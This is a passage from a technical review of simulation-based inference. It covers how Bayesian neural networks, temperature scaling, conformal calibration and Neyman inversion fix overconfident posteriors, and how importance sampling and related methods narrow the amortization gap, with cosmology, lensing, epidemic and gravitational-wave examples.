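The average over candidate posteriors is calibrated because it equals the mean of the Gaussian process, which is the parameter prior, and the prior has correct coverage. This proof does not depend on the kernel, so the result holds for any kernel. The kernel used in the experiments makes two values of f strongly correlated only if both their parameters and their data are close together, and it sets the standard deviation of f to half the prior density.

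Turning this into a prior on weights takes another round of optimization:

1. Give each weight its own Gaussian prior, with an adjustable mean and standard deviation.
2. Draw a set of parameter and data values at random from the ranges they can take. If one knows these ranges in advance, this needs no simulations.
3. Draw several networks from the current weight prior and compute their densities at those points.
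4. Adjust the means and standard deviations to reduce the KL divergence between the distribution of these densities and the Gaussian process.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new points.

On SLCP, the tuned prior had almost perfect coverage before training. It can't match the Gaussian process exactly, because a Gaussian process also produces functions that are negative in places or don't integrate to one, while a flow always returns a valid density. Delaunoy and colleagues argue that this mismatch does no harm, since every function the network can produce is also possible under the Gaussian process.

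### Why the proof stops when training starts

The proof covers the Gaussian process before it is fitted to any simulations. Training moves the average away from the parameter prior, as it must for the estimator to be useful, and the theorem then no longer applies. The theorem also holds for every kernel, even unreasonable ones, which suggests that it can imply little about a trained estimator.

Exact Bayesian averaging also gives correct coverage after training, but only on average over problems drawn from the prior. This does not guarantee correct coverage for a real simulator, which is a single fixed problem. Delaunoy and colleagues chose their kernel for simplicity, not because real posteriors resemble draws from the resulting prior.

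The averaging is also approximate, because a network has too many weights to compute p(w | S) exactly. Delaunoy and colleagues approximate it by variational inference, with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Variational inference tends to give distributions that are too narrow, so the sampled networks may disagree too little, and the final posterior could become overconfident again. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, likewise argues that the quality of Bayesian neural networks in general depends critically on the prior and the variational approximation.

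### Results with very few simulations

Delaunoy and colleagues compared Bayesian versions of NPE and NRE with standard networks, balanced networks and ensembles of five. They tested them on SLCP, Two Moons, Lotka–Volterra and spatial SIR, using as few as about ten simulations. They summarized each coverage curve by its average height above the diagonal, which is positive for a conservative estimator and negative for an overconfident one. An estimator can therefore score zero if its credible regions are too narrow at some credibility levels and too wide at others.

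The 2024 paper reports positive values even at about ten simulations and concludes that scientists can use the method reliably when simulations are scarce. Delaunoy's thesis, completed four months later, more cautiously describes the values as positive "or only slightly negative" and adds that conservative coverage is not theoretically guaranteed. It still finds a significant improvement over the other methods.

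Good coverage is less impressive with so few simulations, because the estimator starts from a distribution that already has it. Delaunoy and colleagues measured how much the sampled networks disagreed on SLCP. Disagreement was low at the smallest budgets, where most networks returned slight variations of the parameter prior. It rose as the networks began to learn, then fell as more simulations reduced the uncertainty about the posterior. With ten simulations, a scientist mostly learns that the data haven't narrowed the parameters down. This result is of little use as an inference, though it is correct and much better than the small, misplaced regions that standard NPE gave on the same problem.

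The caution also persists for longer than it should. According to the thesis, Bayesian networks may need "a few orders of magnitude" more simulations than standard ones to give the true parameters the same log-density. To speed up learning, Delaunoy and colleagues reduce the influence of the weight prior with a factor T, called the temperature. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q(w)}\Big[\sum_i \log q_w(\theta_i \mid x_i)\Big] - T\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

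where q(w) is the variational approximation to the weight posterior. Setting T = 1 gives the usual Bayesian objective. With T = 0.01, the estimators reached high log-densities with fewer simulations but were sometimes overconfident. On SLCP at small budgets, their 95% regions left out parameter values that belonged in the posterior, though fewer than standard NPE did. Delaunoy and colleagues advise raising T if the coverage test shows overconfidence and lowering it if the posteriors are too vague. This brings back the tuning that a principled prior might have been expected to avoid, and it requires test simulations, which are scarce in exactly these cases.

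### A cosmology test

The method is intended for simulators like Quijote, another collection of simulated universes. Its 44,100 simulations took more than 35 million processor hours, or about 800 hours each. Delaunoy and colleagues used 2,000 of them to infer the same two parameters as in the CAMELS test, this time from 24 summary values describing how galaxies cluster at different distances. They trained on up to 1,800 simulations and tested on the other 200.

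A single NPE network could be overconfident when trained on few simulations. The Bayesian version was conservative and gave the true parameters a higher log-density. It needed only a few hundred simulations to produce well-calibrated and informative posteriors.

This is encouraging, since the method improved coverage without making the posteriors less informative. But it needed T = 0.01 to perform reasonably, and that setting sometimes gave overconfident posteriors on the benchmarks. The 200 test cases are also too few to rule out a small shortfall in coverage. The comparison left out ensembles, and five ordinary networks might have achieved much of the same improvement with far less effort.

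### Computing cost and later evidence

A Bayesian network takes about as long to train as a standard one, but the weight prior has to be fitted first. Most of the extra computation comes after training, because Delaunoy and colleagues average 100 sampled networks for every prediction. Each prediction therefore takes 100 times as much computation as with a single network, compared with five times for an ensemble of five. A coverage test with 5,000 pairs and 1,000 posterior samples per pair would need 500 million density evaluations. The whole study used about 25,000 GPU hours, though that covers every method, problem and simulation budget. Delaunoy considers the extra computation negligible when simulations are as slow as Quijote's. For a simulator that takes a fraction of a second, running more simulations makes more sense.

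Ensembles need no new code and can be trained in parallel, but total training time and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls them promising but not scalable for models with billions of parameters, because storing more than a few copies is unrealistic. Most simulation-based inference uses networks small enough that this doesn't matter. Regier trained 30 networks in under six minutes on the Gaussian problem with a flow.

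Evidence from outside simulation-based inference suggests that Bayesian networks may add little to a large ensemble. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of Bayesian ones across several datasets and architectures. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones consistently did better on data like those used in training, though the Bayesian ones did better on unfamiliar data. Coverage tests use data like the training data, so this result favours ordinary ensembles. The result is weaker evidence about problems with only a few dozen simulations, where the tuned weight prior has the most influence.

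Later comparisons don't settle whether to average several networks or use a Bayesian one. Regier tested mixtures but not Bayesian networks, and the 2026 comparison by Laplante and colleagues included neither. For a scientist who has already trained one overconfident network, training four more and averaging them is easier than switching to a Bayesian network. The case for a Bayesian network is strongest when each simulation takes days and a standard network would give a confident answer from only a few dozen runs.

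## Recalibrating credible regions after training

The remedies described so far change how networks are trained or add more networks. A scientist who already has an overconfident network can instead keep it unchanged and correct its credible regions, using simulated pairs like those used in a coverage test. One such correction, conformal calibration, guarantees the stated coverage on average with a finite number of pairs, however badly the network was trained.

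### Relabelling the levels

The simplest repair is to use the coverage curve to find the nominal level that gives the desired coverage. Suppose an estimator's posteriors are centred correctly but have only 0.8 of the true standard deviation, so that its nominal 95% interval covers only 88%. To cover 95%, the interval must extend 1.96 true standard deviations to each side, which is 1.96/0.8 = 2.45 estimated ones. An interval of that width contains 98.6% of the estimated posterior probability, so the scientist can report the nominal 98.6% interval as a 95% interval.

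The density ranks uᵢ from the coverage test give the new level. If 5% of them lie below 0.014, the nominal 98.6% region misses 5% of the true parameters, so it can serve as the 95% region. Delaunoy notes that this recalibration gives exactly the right expected coverage with infinitely many test pairs, but has no guarantee with a finite number.

Relabelling becomes impractical when the overconfidence is severe. If the reported standard deviation is half the true one, a region needs a nominal level of 99.991% to cover the true parameter 95% of the time. Only about one posterior sample in 11,000 falls outside that region, so 1,000 samples are far too few to locate its edge.

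### Rescaling the density

Relabelling leaves the posterior density as it was. Temperature scaling corrects the density too, by multiplying every reported standard deviation by one factor T. For Gaussian posteriors with d parameters and reduced chi-square χ², this changes the average log-density on new pairs by

$$-d\log T+\frac{d}{2}\,\chi^2\left(1-\frac{1}{T^2}\right)$$

which is largest at T² = χ². The best factor is therefore the one that makes the new chi-square equal to 1.

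Regier fitted T on 10,000 new pairs for the Gaussian problem with 200 parameters. This lowered the reduced chi-square of standard NPE from 1.095 to 1.002. Its held-out log-likelihood rose by only 0.4, a small part of its 12.9-point gap to cross-fitting, because rescaling cannot make the means more accurate.

Estimating a single factor takes few simulations. Each pair in this problem gives 200 squared errors, so 100 pairs would determine T² to within about 1%. If the simulator is slow, the other 9,900 pairs are better used for training.

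### Split conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns relabelling into a procedure with a finite-sample guarantee. It was developed for prediction problems, and Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*, applied it to amortized posteriors. The "split" version keeps the calibration pairs separate from the training pairs:

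1. Fix the trained network and simulate n new pairs (θᵢ, xᵢ).
2. Give each pair the score sᵢ = 1/q(θᵢ | xᵢ), which is high when the network assigned low density to the true parameter.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a 90% region and n = 999, this is the 900th.
4. For the real observation x, keep every θ whose score 1/q(θ | x) is no higher than that value.

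The proof needs only a counting argument. Add the score of the real observation's true parameter to the n calibration scores. If the real pair comes from the same prior and simulator, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The region contains the true parameter whenever the new score is among the k smallest, which has probability k/(n + 1), or 900/1,000 in the example. Rounding k up can only raise this probability, and by less than 1/(n + 1), so if ties have probability zero,

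$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P\big(\theta\in C(x)\big)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Here C(x) is the region from step 4. The argument holds for any score and for a network of any quality, provided that neither was fitted to the calibration pairs. The method can therefore be used with diffusion models, which return samples without a density. *CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) smooths the samples into an approximate density and uses that as the score.

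The method needs only 19 calibration pairs for a 95% region and 99 for a 99% region. With fewer, the required k exceeds n and the region has to include every parameter value. But the guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration pairs, whereas a scientist calibrates once. For a 90% region, the coverage from a single calibration set varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point for 999 pairs and about 3 points for 99. Nearly half of all calibration sets give slightly less than 90%.

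### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over observations, and split conformal calibration can make the coverage of an exact posterior's regions worse for individual observations. Suppose that half of all observations give a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation 1, the other half give one with standard deviation 10, and the network returns both exactly. Its 90% regions then have 90% coverage in both groups before calibration. Step 4 applies the same density threshold to every observation, although the narrow posteriors have ten times the peak density of the wide ones. The calibrated regions still have 90% coverage overall, but 99% for the narrow posteriors and 81% for the wide ones.

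Patel and colleagues write that if the network recovers the true posterior, their method returns that posterior's usual highest-density regions at the stated level. The example shows that this claim fails whenever the right threshold differs between observations. They argue more convincingly that average coverage can be enough for an astronomer who analyses 10,000 objects and draws conclusions from all of them together.

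The counting argument also requires the real pair to come from the prior and simulator used for calibration, so it does not apply to data unlike the simulations.

The guarantee also does not limit the size of the region. An estimator that always returns a uniform prior gives every parameter value the same score, so its region is the entire prior range. To avoid large regions, Patel and colleagues calibrate several candidate networks and choose the one whose regions have the smallest average volume. They then simulate a second calibration set and recompute the threshold, because they used the first set to choose the network and its scores are no longer exchangeable with a new score.

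Conformal calibration corrects the credible region but not other probabilities computed from the density. For example, an estimator whose standard deviation is 0.8 times the true value still assigns a probability of 0.6% to a hypothesis whose correct probability is 2.3%. Temperature scaling with T = 1.25 would correct this probability.

### Thresholds that adapt to the observation

A method can guarantee exact coverage at every observation only if it makes strong assumptions or its regions can be uselessly large. Cabezas and colleagues propose two ways to come closer to this coverage.

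The first, called CDF, replaces the density score with the share of posterior samples whose density is at least as high as that of the true parameter. Apart from ties, this share is one minus the density rank, so the method amounts to relabelling the levels with the conformal choice of k. In the example with narrow and wide posteriors, it restores 90% coverage for both, because the ranks of an exact posterior are uniform at every observation.

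CDF still applies one new level to all observations, so it can't correct for overconfidence that varies between them. If a network's standard deviation is 0.8 times the true value for half of the observations and correct for the rest, the relabelled 95% region covers about 93% of the first half and 97% of the second. Cabezas and colleagues prove that coverage becomes correct at almost every observation, but only in the limit where the network becomes exact.

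Their second method, LoCart, fits a regression tree that predicts the score from the data. The tree divides the possible observations into groups with similar scores, and each group gets its own conformal threshold. The coverage guarantee then holds within each group, even if the network is poor. The groups are coarse, however. In the main experiments, each had to contain at least 300 of the 2,000 calibration pairs, so there were at most six. The proof also requires separate pairs for building the tree and setting the thresholds. Cabezas and colleagues used the same pairs for both because this made little difference in practice, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their results.

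They tested both methods on ten benchmarks, using 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration. Because the true posteriors were available, they could measure how far coverage was from 90% at individual observations. With NPE, their methods did significantly better than the alternatives on eight of the ten benchmarks. On Lotka–Volterra, the single density threshold of Patel and colleagues did best. With a diffusion model in place of NPE, LoCart was among the best methods on seven.

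For seven of the benchmarks, true posterior samples existed for only ten observations, so the tests provide little evidence about rare data. The results also depended on the simulation budget. With 2,000 simulations in total, LoCart had 400 calibration pairs to divide and did no better than the single threshold, while CDF was among the best on nine benchmarks.

The areas of the 90% regions show that recalibration doesn't always widen them. Cabezas and colleagues report areas for the three benchmarks with two parameters, given here as multiples of the uncorrected area:

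| Benchmark | Uncorrected | Single density threshold | CDF | LoCart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 1 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Two Moons | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIR epidemic | 1 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

NPE was overconfident on the Gaussian mixture, and all three corrections enlarged its credible regions by about a fifth. On Two Moons its regions were too large, and the corrections shrank them, which a penalty that only makes regions larger could not have done.

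### Coverage for every parameter value

Expected coverage also averages over the prior, and even an exact posterior can have poor coverage for particular parameter values. For example, a parameter might have a standard Gaussian prior and be measured with noise variance 0.25. The exact 95% interval then contains the true value 97% of the time if that value is 0, but 88% of the time if it is 2 and 76% if it is 3, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. Averaged over the prior, coverage is 95%. That average may not satisfy a physicist measuring a constant of nature, because the constant has one fixed value and is not drawn from the prior.

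Neyman inversion, a construction that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1937, gives regions with the stated coverage whatever the true value is. One tests every candidate value at the 5% level and keeps those that the test does not reject. Since the test rejects the true value in only 5% of cases, the region contains it in the other 95%. The difficulty is finding the rejection threshold for every candidate, which would ordinarily take a separate batch of simulations at each one. In 2021 Niccolò Dalmasso and colleagues proposed learning all the thresholds together by quantile regression. Their tests used estimated likelihoods, and Masserano, Dorigo and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-Based Inference with WALDO*, adapted the approach to NPE. For one parameter, it works as follows:

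1. Train NPE as usual, and compute the mean and variance of the estimated posterior for any x.
2. Measure how badly a candidate θ₀ fits the data by

$$\tau(x;\theta_0)=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid x]-\theta_0\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}[\theta\mid x]}$$

3. Simulate a second set of pairs, with parameters spread evenly over their range. Train a regression model on it to predict the 95% quantile of τ(x; θ) from θ.
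4. For the real observation, compute τ on a fine grid of candidates and keep those at or below their predicted quantile.
5. Simulate a third set and check the coverage separately in each part of the parameter range.

In the Gaussian example, the exact 95% posterior interval includes every candidate with τ up to 3.84. The correct threshold is 3.1 for θ₀ = 0 and 5.6 for θ₀ = 2, so inversion makes it easier to exclude values near the centre of the prior and harder to exclude values far from it.

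A good prior still makes the regions smaller, but their coverage holds even with a bad one. It also holds when the network is overconfident, because a variance that is too small raises τ in the second set of simulations as well as on the real data. Masserano and colleagues used the method to infer the energy of muons from the traces they leave in a particle detector, where neural network predictions had been biased.

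The guarantee is weaker than the conformal one in that it holds only if the quantile regression is accurate. The grid in step 4 also limits the method to a few parameters. Correct coverage for every parameter value does not imply correct coverage for every observation. The result is a classical confidence region, so its confidence level is not the probability that the parameter lies inside it once the data are known.

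### One exponent for 100 gravitational lenses

*Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (August 2026) shows how much a correction can vary across a prior. The study infers the matter density and the dark energy parameter w from images of galaxies distorted by gravitational lenses. One lens provides little information about either, so the study adds up the estimated log-ratios of 100 lenses from the same simulated universe. The combined posteriors were overconfident. Increasing the training set from 500,000 to 2 million images made no detectable difference, and attempts at balanced NRE did not remove the overconfidence.

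The calibration step replaces the summed log-ratio by

$$\Gamma\sum_{i=1}^{100}\log r_i+\Delta$$

This is a form of temperature scaling rather than conformal calibration, so it carries no coverage guarantee. The study chose Γ and Δ to make SBC rank histograms as flat as possible on 50 simulated universes, which gave Γ = 0.175 and Δ = 0.119. It describes Δ as a correction for systematic bias, but normalizing the posterior cancels any constant added to the log-ratio, so only Γ has an effect. With a flat prior and a roughly Gaussian posterior, Γ multiplies the standard deviations by 1/√0.175 ≈ 2.4, which is equivalent to counting the 100 lenses as 17 or 18.

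The correction helped on average. Over the whole test region, the distance between the rank histogram and a flat one fell from 0.69 to 0.41 for w and from 0.83 to 0.33 for the matter density. But in five of nine subregions of the parameter space, the distance increased for at least one parameter, although in one of the five the change was negligible. In one subregion where the original posteriors were already fairly well calibrated, it rose from 0.18 to 0.77 for w and from 0.30 to 0.76 for the matter density. In another, the estimates remained biased, but coverage became almost perfect because the posteriors were now wide enough to include the true values.

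A single factor cannot do better than this when a network is overconfident in only some parts of the parameter space. The 50 universes would also have been enough for split conformal calibration, which uses the 46th smallest score as the threshold for a 90% region. This would have guaranteed average coverage over the training prior, but only for regions, and coverage would still have varied across the parameter space.

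### Controlling errors in a measles forecast

Epidemiologists often care more about the case counts a simulator produces than about its parameters. *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (Byun, Yoon and Chang, 2026) therefore calibrates the simulated outputs. It uses conformal risk control, which extends conformal calibration by replacing the check of whether a region contains the true value with any bounded loss that cannot rise as the region grows. The loss in this paper is the share of weeks in which reported cases fall outside a band of simulated epidemic curves.

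The application fits a model with six unknown parameters to a 2010 measles outbreak in Malawi. A network trained by flow matching generates posterior samples. Byun and colleagues rank the samples by estimated density, run the simulator on the highest-ranked ones, and form a band from the resulting curves. They choose the smallest set of samples whose bands miss at most 9.1% of weeks on average across 100 synthetic outbreaks, which is the 10% target after a finite-sample correction. A second version ranks the samples by how close the network's random starting points were to the origin.

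They scored only weeks with at least 300 reported cases:

| Method | Share of weeks missed | Average width of band (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, ranked by density | 13.8% | 3,157 |
| Conformal, ranked by starting point | 13.8% | 2,540 |
| Top 90% of samples, no conformal step | 0% | 6,079 |
| Conventional Bayesian fit by MCMC | 3.4% | 3,527 |

These percentages mean that the conformal bands missed four of the 29 weeks and the MCMC bands missed one. A single outbreak can't confirm or refute a guarantee about averages, so the main finding is that the conformal step made the bands much narrower. The network's bands had been too wide before that step, the opposite of the usual problem.

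The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the real outbreak is exchangeable with the synthetic ones. Byun and colleagues made the synthetic outbreaks by drawing parameters from the estimated posterior for the real data and adding random errors of an assumed form. They acknowledge that they cannot verify this assumption from one observation. The missed weeks are some evidence against it, because they cluster around the peak and the late decline, where the real epidemic was lopsided and the model produces nearly symmetric curves.

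The selected samples do not form a 90% credible region for the parameters. In a test on artificial data, the density version kept only the top 46% of samples, because those were enough to produce bands of the right width. A range for the transmission rate based on that set would not be guaranteed to contain the true value.

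## Accuracy on a single observation and the amortization gap

Recalibration can correct how often credible regions contain the truth on average, but a scientist with one observation needs an accurate posterior for that observation. An amortized network can be accurate on average and still inaccurate for that observation, because it uses the same weights for every observation. Several methods refine the network's posterior estimate for one observation at a time. Most of them need a computable likelihood, and some make coverage much harder to test.

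### Two sources of error

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the error of an amortized estimator in two. For one observation, let p be the exact posterior and q the network's estimate. Let q* be the best member of the same family of densities, fitted to that observation alone. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|\,p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

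The approximation gap arises when the family of distributions is too simple to match the posterior, such as a single Gaussian when the posterior has two peaks. Using one network to select a distribution from that family for every observation adds further error, called the amortization gap.

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders. In these models a generator network turns a short hidden code into an image, and an encoder network infers the code from the image. To find q*, they ignored the encoder and optimized the mean and variance of the code separately for each image. The table gives the gaps in nats (units of natural log-density) for a family of independent Gaussians:

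| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified photographs (CIFAR) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on images of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. A more flexible family of densities can also reduce the gap, because its extra weights partly compensate for the encoder's limits. When Cremer and colleagues reduced the encoder to a linear map, replacing the Gaussians with a normalizing flow lowered the gap on images of digits from 43.2 to 12.9.

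These figures come from training images, which a larger encoder can overfit. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, instead made the encoder smoother by adding noise to its inputs during training. On new digits, the sum of the two gaps fell from 8.5 to 6.3 nats.

The proportions may not carry over to simulation-based inference. An autoencoder trains its generator along with its encoder, and Cremer and colleagues found that the generator adapts so that the chosen family can better approximate its exact posteriors. A physical simulator doesn't adapt, so the approximation gap may matter more there.

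### A gap without overall overconfidence

Cremer and colleagues measure the divergence from q to p, the reverse of the one NPE minimizes. The same split works in either direction, but the direction strongly affects the width of the approximate posterior.

Suppose a network outputs the exact posterior mean for every observation but must use the same standard deviation for all of them. The exact posteriors are Gaussian, with standard deviation 0.5 for half of the observations and 1.5 for the other half. A Gaussian fitted separately to each observation would match its posterior exactly, so the approximation gap is zero and the whole loss is amortization gap.

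In NPE's direction, the best shared variance is the average of the two true ones, (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. In the reverse direction, it is their harmonic mean, 0.45. The average loss is 0.26 nats in both cases, but the 95% intervals behave very differently:

| Divergence minimized | Shared variance | Reduced chi-square | Coverage, narrow half | Coverage, wide half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
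| From p to q (NPE) | 1.25 | 1.0 | Nearly 100% | 86% | 93% |
| From q to p (variational inference) | 0.45 | 2.8 | 99% | 62% | 81% |

The NPE version has a reduced chi-square of exactly 1, so temperature scaling would leave it unchanged. It is slightly overconfident overall at the 95% level but conservative at the 50% level, where its intervals contain 63% of the true values. For an observation in the wide half, the interval excludes the true value almost three times as often as it should.

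The size of the amortization gap is therefore a poor guide to overconfidence. Even an estimator with no gap can be overconfident if the best member of its family is too narrow.

### When a shared network can match separate fits

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, studied when the amortization gap can be closed in models where each data point xₙ has its own hidden variable zₙ, which a network infers from xₙ. The network must give the same answer for identical data points, so if their hidden variables have different optimal approximations, even an arbitrarily large network cannot close the gap.

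They prove that, in general, only simple hierarchical models avoid this problem. In such a model, each data point depends on its own hidden variable and on parameters common to all. For example, suppose xₙ is a common value plus τzₙ plus noise with variance σ². If x̄ is the average of the data, the optimal mean for zₙ is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(x_n-\bar x)$$

and the optimal variance is the same for every n. The network needs to learn only a slope, an intercept and a variance, regardless of the number of data points.

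For some other models, the network needs a wider input. If zₙ depends on the previous data point, the gap can close once the network receives both xₙ₋₁ and xₙ. Margossian and Blei show that even a wider input can't close the gap in a hidden Markov model, where each hidden variable depends on the one before it.

NPE usually gives the network the whole dataset to infer the parameters common to all of it, so identical inputs have identical posteriors. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues cite a 1973 theorem by Brown and Purves showing that, under mild conditions, a single rule can give the optimal answer for every dataset. The network can still fall short of that rule if it is too small, is trained too little, or discards information in its early layers that the later ones need.

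### Summaries that discard information

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) gives a small example of such a loss. A neural process is a network that predicts an unknown function from a few measurements, often by computing features for each measurement and averaging them. In the example, measurements at positions 0.10 and 0.90 have the same average feature, zero, as measurements at 0.45 and 0.55. The first pair is informative and leaves a posterior variance of 0.30, while the second leaves 0.94.

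If both pairs are equally common and NPE has to report one variance for them, the best choice is 0.62. The nominal 95% intervals then have 99.5% coverage for the first pair and 89% for the second, much as in the example with two spreads.

The remedy is to average products of features as well, since the exact variance depends on those products. Young shows that the amortization gap then shrinks roughly as 1/n² instead of 1/n, where n is the number of measurements. With three features, the gap was 5 times smaller than without the products at 50 measurements and 50 times smaller at 500. With eight features and 50 measurements, the advantage disappeared because the additional features had little effect on the posterior.

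Young also found an error in a trained network that stayed at about the same level from 5 to 1,000 measurements. In a Gaussian process with known settings, the width of the exact posterior depends only on the measurement positions. The network pooled positions and values, so the width of its posterior also varied with the values. Young recommends computing the width from the positions alone, but cautions that this may be a mistake when the settings are unknown, because the values then carry information about them.

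Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, separate this kind of failure from errors in the density estimate. Call the compressed data s(x), the output of a summary network. A second network, the inference network, turns s into a posterior. The expected error of the whole estimator is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid s)\big)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid s)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid s)\big)$$

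The first term, the representation gap, measures the information lost in the summary. The second measures how poorly the inference network uses the information that remains. Only the second can make average coverage wrong. In the example with two spreads, suppose the summary keeps the posterior mean but not which half the observation belongs to. A perfect inference network would return an equal mixture of the two Gaussians. Its 95% intervals would contain the true parameter for nearly 100% of observations in the narrow half and 90% in the wide half, which is exactly 95% overall. An average coverage test would not detect the lost information, although a local coverage test could.

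To diagnose a representation gap, Olischläger and colleagues check how well linear combinations of the summaries predict each linear combination of the parameters, and report the lowest correlation. They prefer posterior means from a trusted method as the target. The true parameters of simulations also work, but the correlation is then below 1 even for perfect summaries. If the data remove only half of the prior variance of some combination, the highest possible correlation for it is √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

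A low correlation suggests that the problem is in the summary network. If the correlation is high but the posterior is poor, the inference network is more likely the cause. However, the test with posterior means checks only the centre of the posterior, so the summary in the example above that lost information about the width would still get a perfect score.

Training can get stuck with a poor summary because the inference network learns not to use an uninformative summary value, so the summary network receives no signal for improving it. Olischläger and colleagues address this by adding a loss that trains part of the summary to predict the posterior mean. For gravitational lenses with 17 unknown parameters, this raised the lowest correlation to at least 0.87, from 0.61 with one type of flow and 0.73 with flow matching. The posteriors also became narrower and better calibrated. In a study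 of gut bacteria in mice, the extra loss gave no consistent benefit. The weakest of four summary networks still performed worse than the others, probably because of its architecture, which a change in training can't fix.

### Reweighting the network's samples

If one can compute the likelihood, importance sampling corrects the network's posterior without any retraining:

1. Draw n parameter vectors θᵢ from the network's posterior q(θ | x).
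2. Give each a weight

$$w_i=\frac{p(x\mid\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i\mid x)}$$

3. Use the weighted samples in place of the original ones. Values that the network made too probable get low weights, and values that it made too improbable get high ones.
4. Compute the sample efficiency, which is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if a few dominate:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

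For an exact network, every weight equals the evidence p(x). For a Gaussian posterior with variance σ² and an estimate with the right mean and variance s², the efficiency with many samples is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2s^2-\sigma^2}}{s^2}$$

In the example with two spreads, the NPE version has an efficiency of 60% for both halves, so 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 6,000 from the exact posterior. The variational version's variance on the wide half is 0.45, less than half the true variance of 2.25, so the importance weights have infinite variance and no number of draws gives a dependable result.

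With d independent parameters, the efficiency is this value raised to the power d, so overconfidence lowers it quickly as d grows. For 15 parameters, the efficiency is 35% if the reported standard deviations are 1.25 times the true ones, but 6% if they are 0.8 times the true ones.

The best-known application is to gravitational waves from merging black holes, where the likelihood is computable but slow. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, reweighted samples from an NPE network called DINGO for 42 detected mergers. They analysed each event with two models of the waveform, using 100,000 draws, one graphics processor and 64 processor cores:

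| Waveform model | Median efficiency | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
| Faster (IMRPhenomXPHM) | 10.9% | Usually under 1 hour |
| Slower (SEOBNRv4PHM) | 4.4% | About 10 hours |

Standard samplers would need several months per event with the slower model. The network's posterior was accurate for most events before reweighting, but for GW151012 its estimate of a mass parameter was visibly off, with a divergence of 0.053 nats from a long MCMC run. After reweighting, the largest divergence for any parameter was 0.0022 nats, just above the 0.002 nats below which astronomers treat two posteriors as indistinguishable.

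Importance sampling needs good estimates of every parameter, even uninteresting ones. DINGO often returned the prior for the phase of the wave. This did little harm to its estimates of the other parameters but would have made most importance weights very small, so Dax and colleagues drew the phase from the likelihood instead. An earlier network for locating mergers on the sky used simpler densities, which *Swift sky localization of gravitational waves using deep learning seeded importance sampling* (2021) reports were sometimes too crude for efficient reweighting.

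A high efficiency doesn't prove that the posterior is correct. Suppose the exact posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and the network reproduces one perfectly but misses the other. All the weights are equal and the efficiency is 100%, although half of the posterior is missing. Dax and colleagues argue that NPE avoids this because its training objective heavily penalizes leaving out regions of the posterior. That is a good reason to prefer NPE to variational inference for the first step, but the objective ensures coverage of every peak only in the limit of unlimited simulations. Dax and colleagues partly check for the problem by fitting a flow to a million samples from a conventional sampler and reweighting samples from that flow instead of DINGO's. The resulting estimate of the evidence agreed closely with DINGO's.

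Reweighting also makes coverage harder to test, because the correction has to be repeated for every test pair. With 1,000 pairs, this would take up to six weeks on the hardware above for the faster waveform model and about 14 months for the slower one. Testing the uncorrected network still takes little compute, but it does not measure the coverage of the corrected posteriors.

### Retraining near the observation

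When the likelihood can't be computed, sequential training is still possible, using the amortized posterior in place of the first round. In the example with two spreads, a network retrained only on data similar to the real observation would learn the variance for the half containing that observation, even if it could still output only one variance.

The main risk is that the region chosen by the first network excludes the true value. Suppose the network's posterior for one parameter has a standard deviation 0.8 times the true one. Discarding everything outside its 99% interval then removes the true value in 4% of cases. Using the 99.99% interval lowers this to 0.2%, but the region is wider and fewer simulations are useful. Starting with a deliberately conservative estimator, such as a balanced network or an ensemble, makes the first truncation safer.

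Retraining also gives up cheap coverage testing, except within the region that remains after truncating the prior.

### Starting a conventional method from the network's answer

A network's posterior can also serve as the starting point for an older algorithm. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) describes semi-amortized inference, in which the network proposes a mean and variance and gradient steps then improve them for one observation. This directly targets the amortization gap. In the example with two spreads, the variance would move from 1.25 to exactly 0.25 or 2.25.

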